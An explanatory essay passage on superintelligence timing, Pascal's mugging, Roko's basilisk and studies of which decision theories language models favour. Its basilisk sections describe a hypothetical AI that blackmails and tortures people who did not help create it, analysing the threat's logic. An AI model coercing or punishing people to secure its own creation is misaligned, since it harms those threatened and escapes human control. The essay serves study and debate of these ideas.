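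The model exaggerates the harm of a short wait because it uses a constant death rate of 2.5% a year for people with 40 years left, most of whom are unlikely to die in the next five years. Even across the whole world population, 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or less than 0.8%.

A more detailed version of the model divides the wait into two parts. Bostrom expects safety work to progress fastest just after developers have a system capable of superintelligence, because they can then test the system itself and use it to help with the work. In many of his scenarios it is best to reach that point quickly and then pause for a few months or years before full deployment. He summarises this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He doesn't recommend a particular policy, and he warns that a badly run pause could drive the work into secret or military programmes.

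In an earlier paper, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) also found that a risk of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, which surprised him. He found it worrying that, in the model, selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more risk.

### What a distant year is worth

The threshold of 96% treats a year of life in the 2900s as worth as much as next year, apart from the chance of not living to see it. People may also have what economists call a pure time preference, which means caring less about a benefit simply because it is later. Even a modest discount rate makes a large difference to the choice between launching now and never launching:

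| Yearly discount rate | Highest acceptable risk of death |
|---|---|
| 0% | 96% |
| 1% | 69% |
| 3% | 44% |
| 10% | 19% |

At a 3% discount rate, a life expectancy of 40 years is worth about 18 undiscounted years and one of 1,000 years about 32, so someone who accepts Irving's estimate of 50% should refuse to launch now. But if each year after a successful launch is twice as good as a year now, the threshold goes back up to 72%, above Irving's estimate. Bostrom notes that if the improvement in quality is large enough, discounting becomes a reason to launch earlier, since an impatient person doesn't want to wait for the better life.

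Discounting does more damage to the argument about astronomical waste. At 3% a year, raising the chance of a good future from 50% to 51% justifies a delay of about eight months, not 10 million years. Bostrom wrote in 2003 that his conclusion could hold under "some degree" of discounting, but it can't hold at a constant rate this high. He also observed that utilitarians commonly reject discounting moral goods, with good reason, since it is hard to see why someone's suffering should matter less because of the century she lives in.

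A person's attitude to her own future is more open to dispute. Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* discusses the self-interest theory, which says that we should aim for whatever makes our own lives go best. This theory is temporally neutral, so it requires equal concern for all parts of one's life. The book contrasts it with the present-aim theory, on which our reasons depend on what we want or value now. Under the simplest version of the present-aim theory, a woman who cares about the next few decades and hardly at all about the ninth century of her life has little reason to risk those decades to reach it. She would have a strong reason to take the risk if she longed to see the year 2900.

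A defender of neutrality can say that she will care about her ninth century when she gets there. Parfit replied that other people care about their lives too, yet the self-interest theory lets her favour her own. If her reasons can depend on who she is, it is unclear why they can't also depend on when she is deciding. Parfit still thought some patterns of concern were irrational, such as that of an imagined man who cares about pain on any day except a future Tuesday.

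Caring less about the distant future seems less arbitrary than that. Parfit thought that what matters in survival is psychological continuity and connectedness, and that connections such as memories and intentions weaken over time. A woman of 900 might remember almost nothing of being 40 and share few of her aims. If so, her younger self may reasonably care less about her. She would be discounting for lost connections, not for time itself, so the discount wouldn't apply if a technology kept her memories and character intact.

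Added years may also be worth less the more of them one has. Few people would accept a coin toss that doubled their remaining lifespan on heads and killed them on tails. To allow for this, Bostrom uses a curve from health economics on which the value of *y* good years is proportional to *y*⁰·⁷⁴. Without discounting, this lowers the 96% threshold only to 91%. But someone whose preferences follow this curve would take a 40% chance of immediate death to double her remaining 40 years, which seems reckless. If she would take at most a 10% chance, and her preferences follow a curve of the same form, her threshold for 1,000 years is 39%.

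A more extreme view is that about 70 years can fill a life. Living for centuries would then add almost nothing, and only a better quality of life could justify the risk. Bostrom replies that old age now brings illness, loneliness and dependence, which explain why people may not want more of it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. His reply shows that we shouldn't assume people will have had enough at 70, but it gives little evidence about whether they will want the 600th year as much as the 60th.

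### Risks to people who did not agree

Launching a superintelligence puts everyone at risk, including people who would refuse, whereas a heart patient who chooses an operation risks only her own life. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, complains that Bostrom doesn't mention consent. He thinks requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but that developers should have the consent of a solid majority. He also doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000.

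Refusing to gamble on superintelligence also forces people to wait who did not agree to it. Someone with a terminal illness may see superintelligence as her only chance, and a majority of healthy people could vote to make her wait. Bostrom accepts that people's interests conflict here. Under his formula, if the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, a man with eight years left gains from an immediate launch. A child with 75 years left does best to wait about 15 years, until the risk is down to 11%. The old, the sick and the poor usually have less to lose, so giving extra weight to the worst off tends to favour an earlier launch.

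An average can also hide who benefits and who dies. Bostrom writes that the probability of catastrophe could stand for the expected fraction of people who die. In the comments on the LessWrong version of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, one reader applied this to a deal that kills 97% of people now and gives the remaining 3% another 1,400 years each. Averaged over everyone, that is 42 years, slightly better than the 40 they would have had. The reader expected people to find the deal morally reprehensible, although it scores the same in the simple model as a 3% chance that everybody survives. Most people would probably see a difference, because the deal sacrifices some people to give others extra years. But a person who doesn't know which group she will be in has the same chance of a long life under either gamble.

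Other readers objected that the model includes no outcome worse than death. One thought that a few powerful people would probably control the technology and keep everyone else in permanent servitude. If this would be as bad for the woman as 1,000 good years would be good, she should accept only if her chance of success exceeds her chance of servitude by more than four percentage points. With a 30% chance of servitude, she would need a chance of success above 34%, so even a 40% chance of being killed would be too high.

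Readers also pointed to other ways of living longer, including cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) and medical progress without superintelligence. Bostrom agreed that advances in either would be a reason to wait longer. One reader complained that Bostrom considers what would happen if death rates fell without superintelligence but never estimates how likely this is. If ordinary medicine could give people another 200 years, the 96% threshold would fall to 80%.

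Much of the criticism was about Bostrom's decision to count only the interests of existing people. In an interview reported in Futurism's *Man Behind Simulation Hypothesis Warns That Extinction of Humanity Is a Risk*, the journalist Steven Levy pointed out to him that if everybody dies, nobody else is born. Bostrom answered that the paper was about a different question, namely what would be best for people alive now. On LessWrong he said he wouldn't endorse this view all things considered, but that it might be one component of a better one.

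Existing people often care about what happens after they die. One LessWrong reader modified Bostrom's model to suppose that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. With a risk that starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, this would extend the best wait from about nine years to nearly 20 and reduce the risk at launch from 19% to 6%. A small sacrifice reduces the risk this much because life expectancy changes slowly around the launch date that maximizes it. Bostrom's results are therefore of little use in deciding what people with ordinary concern for their descendants should want.

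### One person's contribution

The argument so far concerns what humanity should do, but an individual deciding whether to donate to an AI laboratory controls much less. Suppose that a million people each make the same donation, and together they bring a safe superintelligence forward by one day. If a donor's yearly risk of dying is 2.5%, that day raises her chance of living to see it by about one in 15,000. Her own donation contributes a millionth of that increase, or about one in 15 billion. If success would give her 1,000 years, her donation adds roughly two seconds to her expected life.

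She also gets nearly the whole benefit if she keeps her money and the others give theirs. Her own longer life is therefore a very weak reason to donate, even if it is a strong reason for her to hope that the project succeeds. The benefit to other people is much larger. With 170,000 deaths a day, bringing the launch forward by a millionth of a day would save 0.17 of a life on average. But if the donation also makes the launch more dangerous, she has to count the added risk to all those people too.

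The donation is worth more than two seconds to her if the reward is larger. If success gave her a billion years of life, it would be worth 25 days, and if success gave her a trillion, it would be worth 68 years. She would then have reason to give up everything she could expect from the rest of her life for a one in 15 billion chance of success.

### Pascal's mugging

Yudkowsky named this problem "Pascal's mugging" in 2007, and Bostrom later retold it as a dialogue. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to return tomorrow with twice what it holds. When Pascal doesn't believe him, the mugger offers more and points out that however little Pascal trusts him, some finite reward would make the bet worth taking. He finally promises 1,000 quadrillion happy days of life, and Pascal hands over the wallet. Unlike Pascal's original wager about God, the mugger's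 argument doesn't need an infinite reward, only a very large one.

Astronomical waste is a real-world application of this reasoning. As Haggstrom notes, Bostrom claimed in 2013 that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives. Anyone who accepts this could justify almost any present sacrifice by arguing that it slightly reduces the risk.

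One answer is that a larger promise deserves less belief. If the probability falls faster than the reward grows, the expected gain shrinks as the mugger raises his offer. The economist Robin Hanson suggested that the probability should fall when the stakes are other people's lives, because in a world with vast numbers of people, very few can decide what happens to all the rest. Yudkowsky objected that someone who took this seriously would have to keep denying that she had such influence despite overwhelming evidence. Another answer is that a second stranger might reward the mugger's target for refusing, just as an Anti-Bob might reward people for not creating Bob. This helps only if the two possibilities are about equally likely. With superintelligence, there is often evidence about which outcome an action makes more likely, so the possibilities needn't cancel out.

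The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson accepts the conclusion that most people find absurd. In a 2022 paper he defends "fanaticism", the view that for any guaranteed benefit and any probability above zero, some finite benefit is so large that having that probability of getting it is better. One of his arguments starts with a certain benefit, then reduces its probability by 1% and makes it as much larger as you like. It seems some increase must be enough to compensate for such a small reduction. After about 2,060 repetitions, the probability is down to one in a billion. Someone who prefers the original benefit must either say that at some step no increase would have been enough, or accept that each option can be better than the one before without the last being better than the first.

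The usual way to avoid fanaticism is to put an upper limit on utility. Suppose that no life, however long, could be worth more to a woman than ten times the 40 years she expects. She should then refuse any gamble with more than a 90% chance of killing her. Her chance of one in 15 billion, whatever the reward, is worth less than a second of her present life.

Wilkinson objects that a limit on the total value of the world makes our choices depend on irrelevant facts. If many people lived happily in ancient Egypt, the world may already be close to the limit, so saving more lives now would add less value. We might then have to study Egyptology before deciding which risks to take for the future. This is a serious problem for using a limit to resist the argument from astronomical waste, but a much less serious one for a woman thinking about her own lifespan, since the happiness of ancient Egyptians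 was never part of her life. She can reasonably think that there is a limit to how good her life could be.

Another proposal is to ignore very small probabilities. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon suggested treating a chance below one in 10,000 as zero. People who followed this rule would refuse the mugger, but they would also not buy the $20 smoke alarm that reduces their chance of dying in a fire by one in 100,000. A lower cut-off would justify buying the alarm and still exclude the donor's one in 15 billion. But small chances add up across a million donors. If each ignores her own contribution, none of them gives, and about 170,000 people die during the day of delay the donors could have prevented.

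## Roko's basilisk: an AI that would punish those who did not help to create it

Someone who gives nothing to a project that might build a superintelligence gets nearly the whole benefit anyway if other people pay for it. In July 2010, a LessWrong user called Roko suggested that the AI might punish such people once it existed. He was writing about coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), Yudkowsky's name for a hypothetical procedure that would let an AI pursue human goals while leaving room for moral progress. A wiki article at LessWrong quotes his central passage and explains the background. The argument goes roughly like this:

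1. If things go well, people will build a superintelligent AI that acts on humanity's CEV and becomes a singleton, a single agent powerful enough to settle how the world is run.
2. Such an AI would want people to have created it as early as possible, because delay costs lives.
3. Donations towards reducing existential risk make this outcome more likely, and people who know about the risks could give much more than they do.
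4. These people would give more if they expected the AI to punish them for holding back.
5. The AI can't threaten anyone before it exists, but people who understand how it would reason can predict whether it would punish them.
6. An AI that takes account of non-causal links would treat its decision about punishment as settling that prediction. It might therefore have precommitted to punish everyone who knew about the risks and gave less than their entire disposable income.
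7. This would be terrible by human standards, so nobody should build an AI of this kind.

Roko thought the AI would particularly target people who had considered this argument, since they would have the best chance of simulating its reasoning. Merely reading the argument would then put a person at risk, so people named it after the basilisk, a legendary reptile that kills with a glance. Roko conceded that the punishment would be unjust, but called the injustice "oh-so-very utilitarian".

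Retellings often drop the last step and present the argument as an appeal for money, but Roko meant it as an objection to building an AI on CEV. *Roko's basilisk may work on humans*, a later forum post, keeps the motive Roko intended for the AI, which tortures a few people so that it will have come into existence earlier and in more worlds, to the benefit of many others.

### When Alice can read Bob's code

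LessWrong's article explains the mechanism with two agents, Alice and Bob. Alice lives first, and she knows the source code of Bob, an AI that will certainly exist later. Bob's code makes him do things Alice likes if she has left him a large sum of money, and things she dislikes if she hasn't. He cannot contact her, but she can predict what he will do, and this seems to force her to leave the money. This is an acausal threat, made by an agent that cannot yet act on its target and effective only because the target predicts it.

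Whether the threat works depends on Bob's decision theory. If he follows CDT, Alice can see from his code that he won't waste resources punishing a choice she has already made. If he follows UDT, or Yudkowsky's earlier timeless decision theory (TDT), he recognises that Alice has something like a copy of his code in her head, so he can treat his decision and her prediction of it as linked, like the twins' choices in the prisoner's dilemma.

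Suppose that leaving the money costs Alice 10 and is worth 50 to Bob, and that punishing her would cost her 100 and him 1. Each of them has two policies:

| | Bob punishes her if she gives nothing | Bob never punishes |
|---|---|---|
| Alice gives only if Bob would punish | Alice −10, Bob 50 | Alice 0, Bob 0 |
| Alice never gives | Alice −100, Bob −1 | Alice 0, Bob 0 |

If Bob would punish and Alice gives in to punishers, neither can do better by changing only their own policy. The same is true if Alice never gives and Bob never punishes. Roko assumed that Alice gives in, but the figures alone don't determine which outcome to expect. In his story, some of the people in Alice's position will also write Bob's code, so they can try to make him an AI that never punishes anyone.

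### What punishing would gain the AI

Suppose the AI exists and some people didn't help create it. Punishing them would use computing power and, if the AI cares about people, cause suffering it would rather avoid. Under causal decision theory, it should leave them alone, because nothing it does now can make its creation happen sooner. It should also leave them alone under evidential decision theory, because it already knows when people created it, so punishing them would not be evidence of an earlier date.

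An AI that follows FDT or UDT compares policies. Let *G* be what it gains from being created earlier if people comply, and let *q* be how much the policy raises the chance that they comply. A policy of punishing is worthwhile only if *qG* is greater than *C*, the utility the AI expects to lose by carrying out the punishments. *C* falls as more people comply, since there are fewer people to punish.

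Suppose that 1,000 people know the argument and can afford to donate, and that 100 of them would donate anyway. Suppose also that each donation saves 0.17 of a life, the figure for a donor who brings the launch forward by a millionth of a day, and that the AI considers each punishment as bad as a death. If ten more people donate because of the policy, it saves 1.7 lives, but the AI has to punish the other 890. The policy would be worthwhile only if it led at least 770 of the 900 people who would otherwise have given nothing to donate.

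The result is very different if the AI also counts people who will never live because of the delay. At Bostrom's cautious figure of ten trillion potential lives a second, each donation would be worth about 860 billion lives. The policy would then be worthwhile if it raised the chance of compliance by about one in a trillion. Against an AI with these values, we need some reason to think that *q* is zero or less, not just that it is small.

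Yudkowsky argued that an AI acting on CEV could not have such a policy, since torture and blackmail are contrary to common human values. That is a good objection to Roko's original version, because CEV is supposed to reflect what people would want. It is less reassuring about an AI with other goals, which might also prefer to be built sooner and wouldn't care how much its victims suffered.

### Why the threat gives the AI so little to gain

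In a 2014 Reddit discussion, Yudkowsky described a more general obstacle. As far as he knew, nobody on Earth, including himself, had the knowledge to make themselves a target, even if they tried. Unlike Alice, who can read Bob's code, people today can't read the code of an AI that nobody has written.

*q* measures how much more likely people are to comply if the AI really would punish them than if it wouldn't, not how frightened they are. A thousand people might give away everything they own because they expect punishment, but *q* is zero if they would have done the same for an AI that was never going to punish anyone.

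A bluff that people believe is better for the AI than a real threat. If Alice can't read Bob's code, her decision can't depend on his actual policy. When she gives him the money, he gets 50 whether or not he would have punished her. When she doesn't, he loses 1 if he punishes her and nothing if he leaves her alone. So he never does better by being a real punisher. Yudkowsky compared the bluff to defecting in a prisoner's dilemma after convincing the other player that you will cooperate. Two AIs that knew each other well might rule out such bluffing, but he saw no reason for a person to try, just to give a blackmailer an incentive to carry out its threats.

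A defender of Roko might reply that a rough prediction could suffice. In Parfit's hitchhiker, paying was the better policy even when the driver was only slightly more likely to rescue people who would pay. But the driver can see the traveller's face, which reveals something about what she will do. People today can't observe anything that the AI's policy has affected. They can only think about how a superintelligence might reason, and for FDT to apply, their thinking would have to reproduce some of its actual reasoning. There is no settled way to measure how much overlap is enough, so it is hard to prove that there is none. For an AI that gains 860 billion lives from each donation, a tiny overlap might seem enough.

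Any such overlap could also work against the AI. Someone who correctly predicts that it will punish people has a strong reason to stop others from building it, as Roko himself concluded. If the policy turns ten people into donors and one capable engineer into an opponent, it may delay the AI's creation. A superintelligence that could weigh the help it gained against the opposition it provoked might find that threatening people had been a mistake. Other possible AIs might also punish people for complying, just as the Anti-Bobs reward people for refusing to create Bob.

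The threat achieves nothing against people who would refuse whatever the AI did, and if the AI can identify them, it gains nothing by punishing them. A single refuser is less protected if the AI can't distinguish her from people who would have given in to a stronger threat. It might then punish everyone who didn't donate, so that nobody could escape by pretending to be stubborn. Refusers are best protected when refusal is common or when the AI can tell who would really refuse.

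One commenter on *(Why) Does the Basilisk Argument fail?*, a forum post about these replies, suggested that people are too lazy for the threat to work and that nobody invests more in beneficial AI because of it. The same commenter had met two people who hoped a future AI would reward them for projects that made its creation more likely. An AI that rewarded its creators would be like the hitchhiker who pays after her rescue. The reward is less ugly than the threat, but people can't verify it any better, and once the AI exists, rewarding people does no more to bring about its creation than punishing them.

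### Accepting trades and refusing threats

Yudkowsky's 2010 reply to Roko, the most quoted from that day, also proposed a policy that people should take part in all positive acausal trades and "ignore all attempts at acausal blackmail". A trade leaves both parties better off than if they had ignored each other, while a threat leaves its target worse off than if the other party had ignored her, whether or not she complies. In the table, Alice loses 10 by giving in to Bob's threat but would have lost nothing if he had never thought of it.

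It is hard to design an agent that can cooperate with others without also exposing it to blackmail. An agent that can bind itself to keep a promise, even after keeping it stops being useful, can also bind itself to carry out a threat. An agent that responds to what others would do is a better trading partner but also an easier target for threats. According to LessWrong's article, the best general response seems to be to precommit, credibly, never to give in to blackmail. An agent that follows updateless decision theory (UDT) needs no separate commitment, because its choice of policy already accounts for who would try to threaten it.

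Yudkowsky has illustrated the idea with the ultimatum game, in which two people lose $10 unless they agree on how to split it. Suppose a woman thinks $5 each is fair, and the other player demands $6. She agrees with a probability slightly below 5/6. He can then expect slightly less than 5/6 × $6 = $5, so he gains nothing by demanding more than his fair share. She would accept a demand for $8 with a probability slightly below 5/8, with the same result. If he demands $6 anyway, she can expect about $3.33, less than the $4 she would get if she always agreed.

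He offered this example in a discussion of "commitment races", in which each side tries to bind itself first so that the other has to adapt. The table for Alice and Bob shows why someone might enter one. Alice does best by paying if she takes it as fixed that Bob has irrevocably bound himself to punish, and Bob does best by leaving her alone if he takes it as fixed that she has bound herself never to pay. Yudkowsky thinks that only agents who respond foolishly to an apparently committed opponent get drawn into these races. His strategy for the ultimatum game supports this, since it gives the same response no matter how early the other player committed.

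But a strategy that works when two people divide $10 may not work against every threat. In 2010, Yudkowsky called the policy of trading and refusing blackmail obvious, but acknowledged that he didn't yet have a version of TDT in which he could prove it. LessWrong's article likewise says that nobody has formally defined an equilibrium without blackmail, or shown that agents following theories such as TDT and UDT would give in to blackmail. It is also hard to decide what counts as ignoring someone, because Bob could say exactly the same thing to Alice whether he is threatening her or proposing a trade. He is threatening her if he was going to help anyway and now says he won't unless she pays, but proposing a trade if he never meant to help and now offers to do so for a fee.

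Some people have proposed threatening the AI in return. A commenter on *(Why) Does the Basilisk Argument fail?* credited Rolf Nelson with the idea of committing to create thousands of AIs that would simulate the whole situation and punish any AI that tortured its simulated people. An AI that couldn't rule out being in one of those simulations would then have a reason to behave well. The original poster replied that this would mean creating minds in order to punish them for disobedience, much as the basilisk does. Yudkowsky suggested destroying agents that threaten to give others the opposite of what they value, but without giving those agents the opposite of what they value. He didn't want reality to fill up with agents that make such threats.

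### Paying a blackmailer who is already there

Schwarz thinks it can be insane to refuse blackmail on the grounds that people who refuse are less likely to face it. Suppose a person has done something that would ruin him if it became public, and a blackmailer will keep quiet for a single payment of $1. The blackmailer is extremely good, though not infallible, at predicting who will pay. The victim is certain he will never be in a similar situation again, so refusing won't discourage anyone else. Schwarz says that of course he should pay. Functional decision theory (FDT) recommends refusing because this makes blackmail less likely, but this man is already being blackmailed, and avoiding it isn't one of his options.

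The case for refusing is weaker than this description suggests, even under FDT. Let ruin cost the man $1,000,000, and suppose that the blackmailer approaches everyone who would pay and, by mistake, a fraction *e* of those who would refuse. A policy of paying costs the amount demanded, and a policy of refusing costs *e* × $1,000,000 on average:

| Demand | Refusing is the better policy if the blackmailer wrongly approaches fewer than |
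|---|---|
| $1 | 1 in 1,000,000 people who would refuse |
| $1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| $100,000 | 1 in 10 |

At an error rate of one in 1,000, refusing a demand for $1 costs $1,000 on average, so a follower of FDT should pay, as Schwarz recommends. FDT and Schwarz disagree only when the error rate is much lower or the demand is much larger. But the demand may depend on the victim's policy. If blackmailers know that someone will pay any sum smaller than the cost of his ruin, they have no reason to ask for only $1.

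Schwarz admits that neither side can prove its judgment from neutral premises. He also proposes another way to get the advantages of refusing. A proud man might prefer to ruin the blackmailer even if it means ruining himself. He can follow CDT and still refuse, because refusing gives him what he most wants, and anyone who knows this will leave him alone. Schwarz would rather build an agent that follows CDT and cares about what happens to others than one that follows FDT. He thinks evolution may have solved the problem similarly, by changing what people care about rather than how they reason. This would make people harder to blackmail, but it also means that a proud man sometimes ruins himself over $1.

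A follower of CDT who was convinced that the AI was coming and would punish her would have the same reason to pay as Schwarz's victim, because donating would cause her to escape. A 2014 article in the magazine *Slate* made the common mistake of suggesting that the basilisk was dangerous only to people who accepted TDT. The AI does need an unusual decision theory, because it has to carry out a punishment that no longer achieves anything. Its ideal target would be someone who can predict its policy accurately and gives in to threats. People who follow UDT are supposed to be worse targets because they may refuse.

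A person could still worry that the AI will punish refusers by mistake or out of malice. If she imagines a bad enough punishment, even a minute chance of it seems to justify giving up her disposable income, just as the promises of Pascal's mugger seemed to justify handing over the money in a wallet. But this fear doesn't depend on the AI having anything to gain, so she has as much reason to consider every other imaginable punisher, including those that would punish her for donating.

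### When the person asking might be simulated

*(Why) Does the Basilisk Argument fail?* tries to make the argument without blackmail. It describes a person deciding whether to do everything she can to create an observer who faces this same question and will suffer horribly if he answers no. She may want to say no, but she would then risk suffering horribly herself, because she might be such an observer, created by somebody who said yes.

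In the Prometheus case, a simulated chooser had to care about someone else to have a reason for taking one box. Here her own fate is at stake, so even a purely selfish person might answer yes. The post offers an argument that she probably is simulated, using Bostrom's self-sampling assumption, on which you should reason as if you were a random member of the set of all observers. It compares two hypotheses:

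- The world is as it seems. It contains about 7 billion people, and perhaps one in 10,000 of them ever considers the question.
- People who answered yes have come to dominate the world, perhaps with the help of AI, and have filled the universe with simulated observers who are considering the question.

She is considering the question now, which has a probability of 0.0001 on the first hypothesis and nearly 1 on the second, so the observation favours the second by a factor of about 10,000.

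A factor of 10,000 doesn't by itself make the second hypothesis probable, because its probability also depends on how plausible it was to begin with. If she first gave it odds of one in a billion, she should now give it one in 100,000. The same factor applies to any other hypothesis that fills the universe with people considering the question, including one in which they will suffer for answering yes. The post acknowledges that the reasoning favours any world full of observers with her exact thoughts, but holds that the second hypothesis at least explains why there would be so many. That is a reason to give it somewhat better initial odds than a universe that punishes people for saying yes, but it hardly makes either one likely.

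The post's author later doubted the calculation because of a different way of counting, which Stuart Armstrong had discussed. Each hypothesis contains exactly one observer who is this particular woman, with her particular experiences. If that is the relevant fact, it is equally probable on both hypotheses, and learning that she is considering the question gives her no evidence about whether she is simulated.

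Another commenter asked why the punishers would go through with it. People who take this argument seriously would worry most about whoever might be simulating *them*, and torturing long-dead people who can no longer affect anything is probably not the best way to placate a simulator. They would have reason to punish others only if they expected to be punished for not doing so. Their own punishers would need a similar reason, and so on. The commenter pointed out that this chain might continue until the universe could no longer support anybody, and the fear driving it would then turn out to have been unfounded.

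### How the forum reacted

Roko reported that the idea had given terrible nightmares to one person at the Singularity Institute, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was then called. Yudkowsky replied with an angry comment, much of it in capital letters, and called Roko an idiot. He said that only thinking about superintelligent blackmailers in sufficient detail could give them a motive to carry out their threats. He doubted that anyone foolish enough to do this knew the necessary details, and wasn't sure that he knew them himself. He then deleted the post and the discussion under it, and banned the topic for several years.

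Yudkowsky later explained on Reddit that he had never believed Roko's version. He thought it was obvious that an AI acting on CEV would not torture people for having heard of an idea. He was alarmed that Roko seemed to believe he had found a thought that would cause future AIs to torture anyone who had it, and had immediately posted it on the public internet. Yudkowsky also feared that some unknown variant might work. Since readers had nothing to gain from any variant, he thought the responsible course was not to spread them.

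Yudkowsky's explanation fits some of what he wrote at the time, including his doubts about whether anyone had enough knowledge to be a target. But he also wrote in the original comment that Roko had potentially given superintelligences a stronger motive "to do extremely evil things". Readers could reasonably take this to mean that he thought the post itself was dangerous. He has since called his outburst foolish and admitted that he failed to make clear he didn't think Roko was right.

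The ban made the argument famous. A few months after it began, an anonymous editor added the story to RationalWiki and wrote that people on LessWrong really believed in the danger. Forum members couldn't discuss the argument on their own site, so RationalWiki remained the main source on it for years. Its editors thought the argument supported Yudkowsky's plans, when it was an objection to them. *Slate* then called the argument the most terrifying thought experiment of all time. Most of the forum's users had in fact rejected it when Roko posted it, usually because an AI that already existed would gain nothing by punishing people. Gwern, a well-known member, said that only a few users seemed to take it very seriously.

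In a 2016 survey of the forum's readers and former readers, 1,469 people answered a question about whether Roko's argument was correct. Of these, 72% said no, 23% said yes but thought its conclusions did not apply for other reasons, and 5% simply said yes. A few percent of people will agree to almost anything in a survey, so the true figure for believers may be lower. About 94% of those who answered another question had never worried about the basilisk or had worried for an hour at most, but four people said they had worried for years. The survey took place six years after Roko's post, so it doesn't show how many people were frightened in 2010.

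### Which decision theory language models favour

An AI that follows CDT or EDT would have no reason to punish people for failing to create it, so it would help to know which theory a future AI is likely to follow. Researchers have begun to study this in language models, using tools such as DTBench, a set of 537 multiple-choice questions about Newcomb's problem and similar cases, most of them written by the decision theorist Caspar Oesterheld. Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks progress in AI, says that 407 of the questions have objectively correct answers and measure how well a model understands decision theory, while the other 130 measure its attitudes, such as whether it recommends one-boxing.

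In 2024, Oesterheld and colleagues found that models that understood decision theory better were more likely to favour one-boxing, as were models that did better on general tests of ability. *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder*, a 2026 forum post, recounts this result and a small test from June 2025 in which every model took one box. The post adds newer models and the smoking lesion problem, and reports that the models took one box but chose to smoke, the combination that Yudkowsky and Soares recommend. Anthropic reported a similar trend in its 2026 evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7, in which more capable models had more favourable attitudes to EDT.

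Models that approve of one-boxing don't always act accordingly. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had nine models play a prisoner's dilemma and told them how similar the other player was, from 0% to 100%. When similarity wasn't mentioned, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. Six models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity, but never when told the other player was identical.

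The models that cooperated mostly explained their choice as the best way to get a high score for themselves, because a similar player would probably do the same. This looks like EDT, but Kundu and colleagues found that some models also responded to similarity scores that were only random noise. Three cooperated at least some of the time when told that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. The experiment used only ten samples for each decision, so small differences between models may not mean much.

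Attitudes can also change with training. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL*, another post from 2026, describes an experiment in which Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, played prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself. Each copy scored 1 if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, it scored 2 and the other scored −1. For each problem, the experimenters collected 16 answers, scored each one against the other 15, and reinforced those that scored above the group's average.

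This method rewards defection even though the copies would all do better by cooperating. If eight of the 16 answers are "cooperate", each of those scores about −0.07 on average, while each "defect" scores about 1.07. The training therefore strengthens whatever reasoning led to defection. By the end, the model was 3.4 times as likely as before to say that CDT was the correct decision theory. On the attitude questions in DTBench, 24 answers moved from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and two moved the other way. The post warns that commercial training is unlikely to resemble this set-up closely, and that developers might be able to reverse the effect easily.

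It is also hard to infer a decision theory from individual answers. *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a review of Anthropic's report on that model, mentions a question about whether an assistant must warn a user when it notices that her program will train an AI agent to behave more in line with CDT than with EDT. Opus 4.7 said no all four times. This counts as the "CDT" answer, but the review points out that the model may have had reasons unrelated to which theory it preferred.

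Even a clear preference for EDT would not be a reason to expect a basilisk, because an AI that follows EDT and already exists gains nothing by punishing people. A preference for FDT or UDT is more relevant. When the Kimi experimenters asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol which theory was correct, both chose FDT 100 times out of 100. But an AI that acted on FDT would still punish people only if the policy's benefits outweighed its drawbacks, and for that, people today would have to be able to tell a real threat from a bluff. Today's models' answers about decision theory are also weak evidence of how a superintelligence would act, especially since 70 steps of training were enough to change Kimi's answers.
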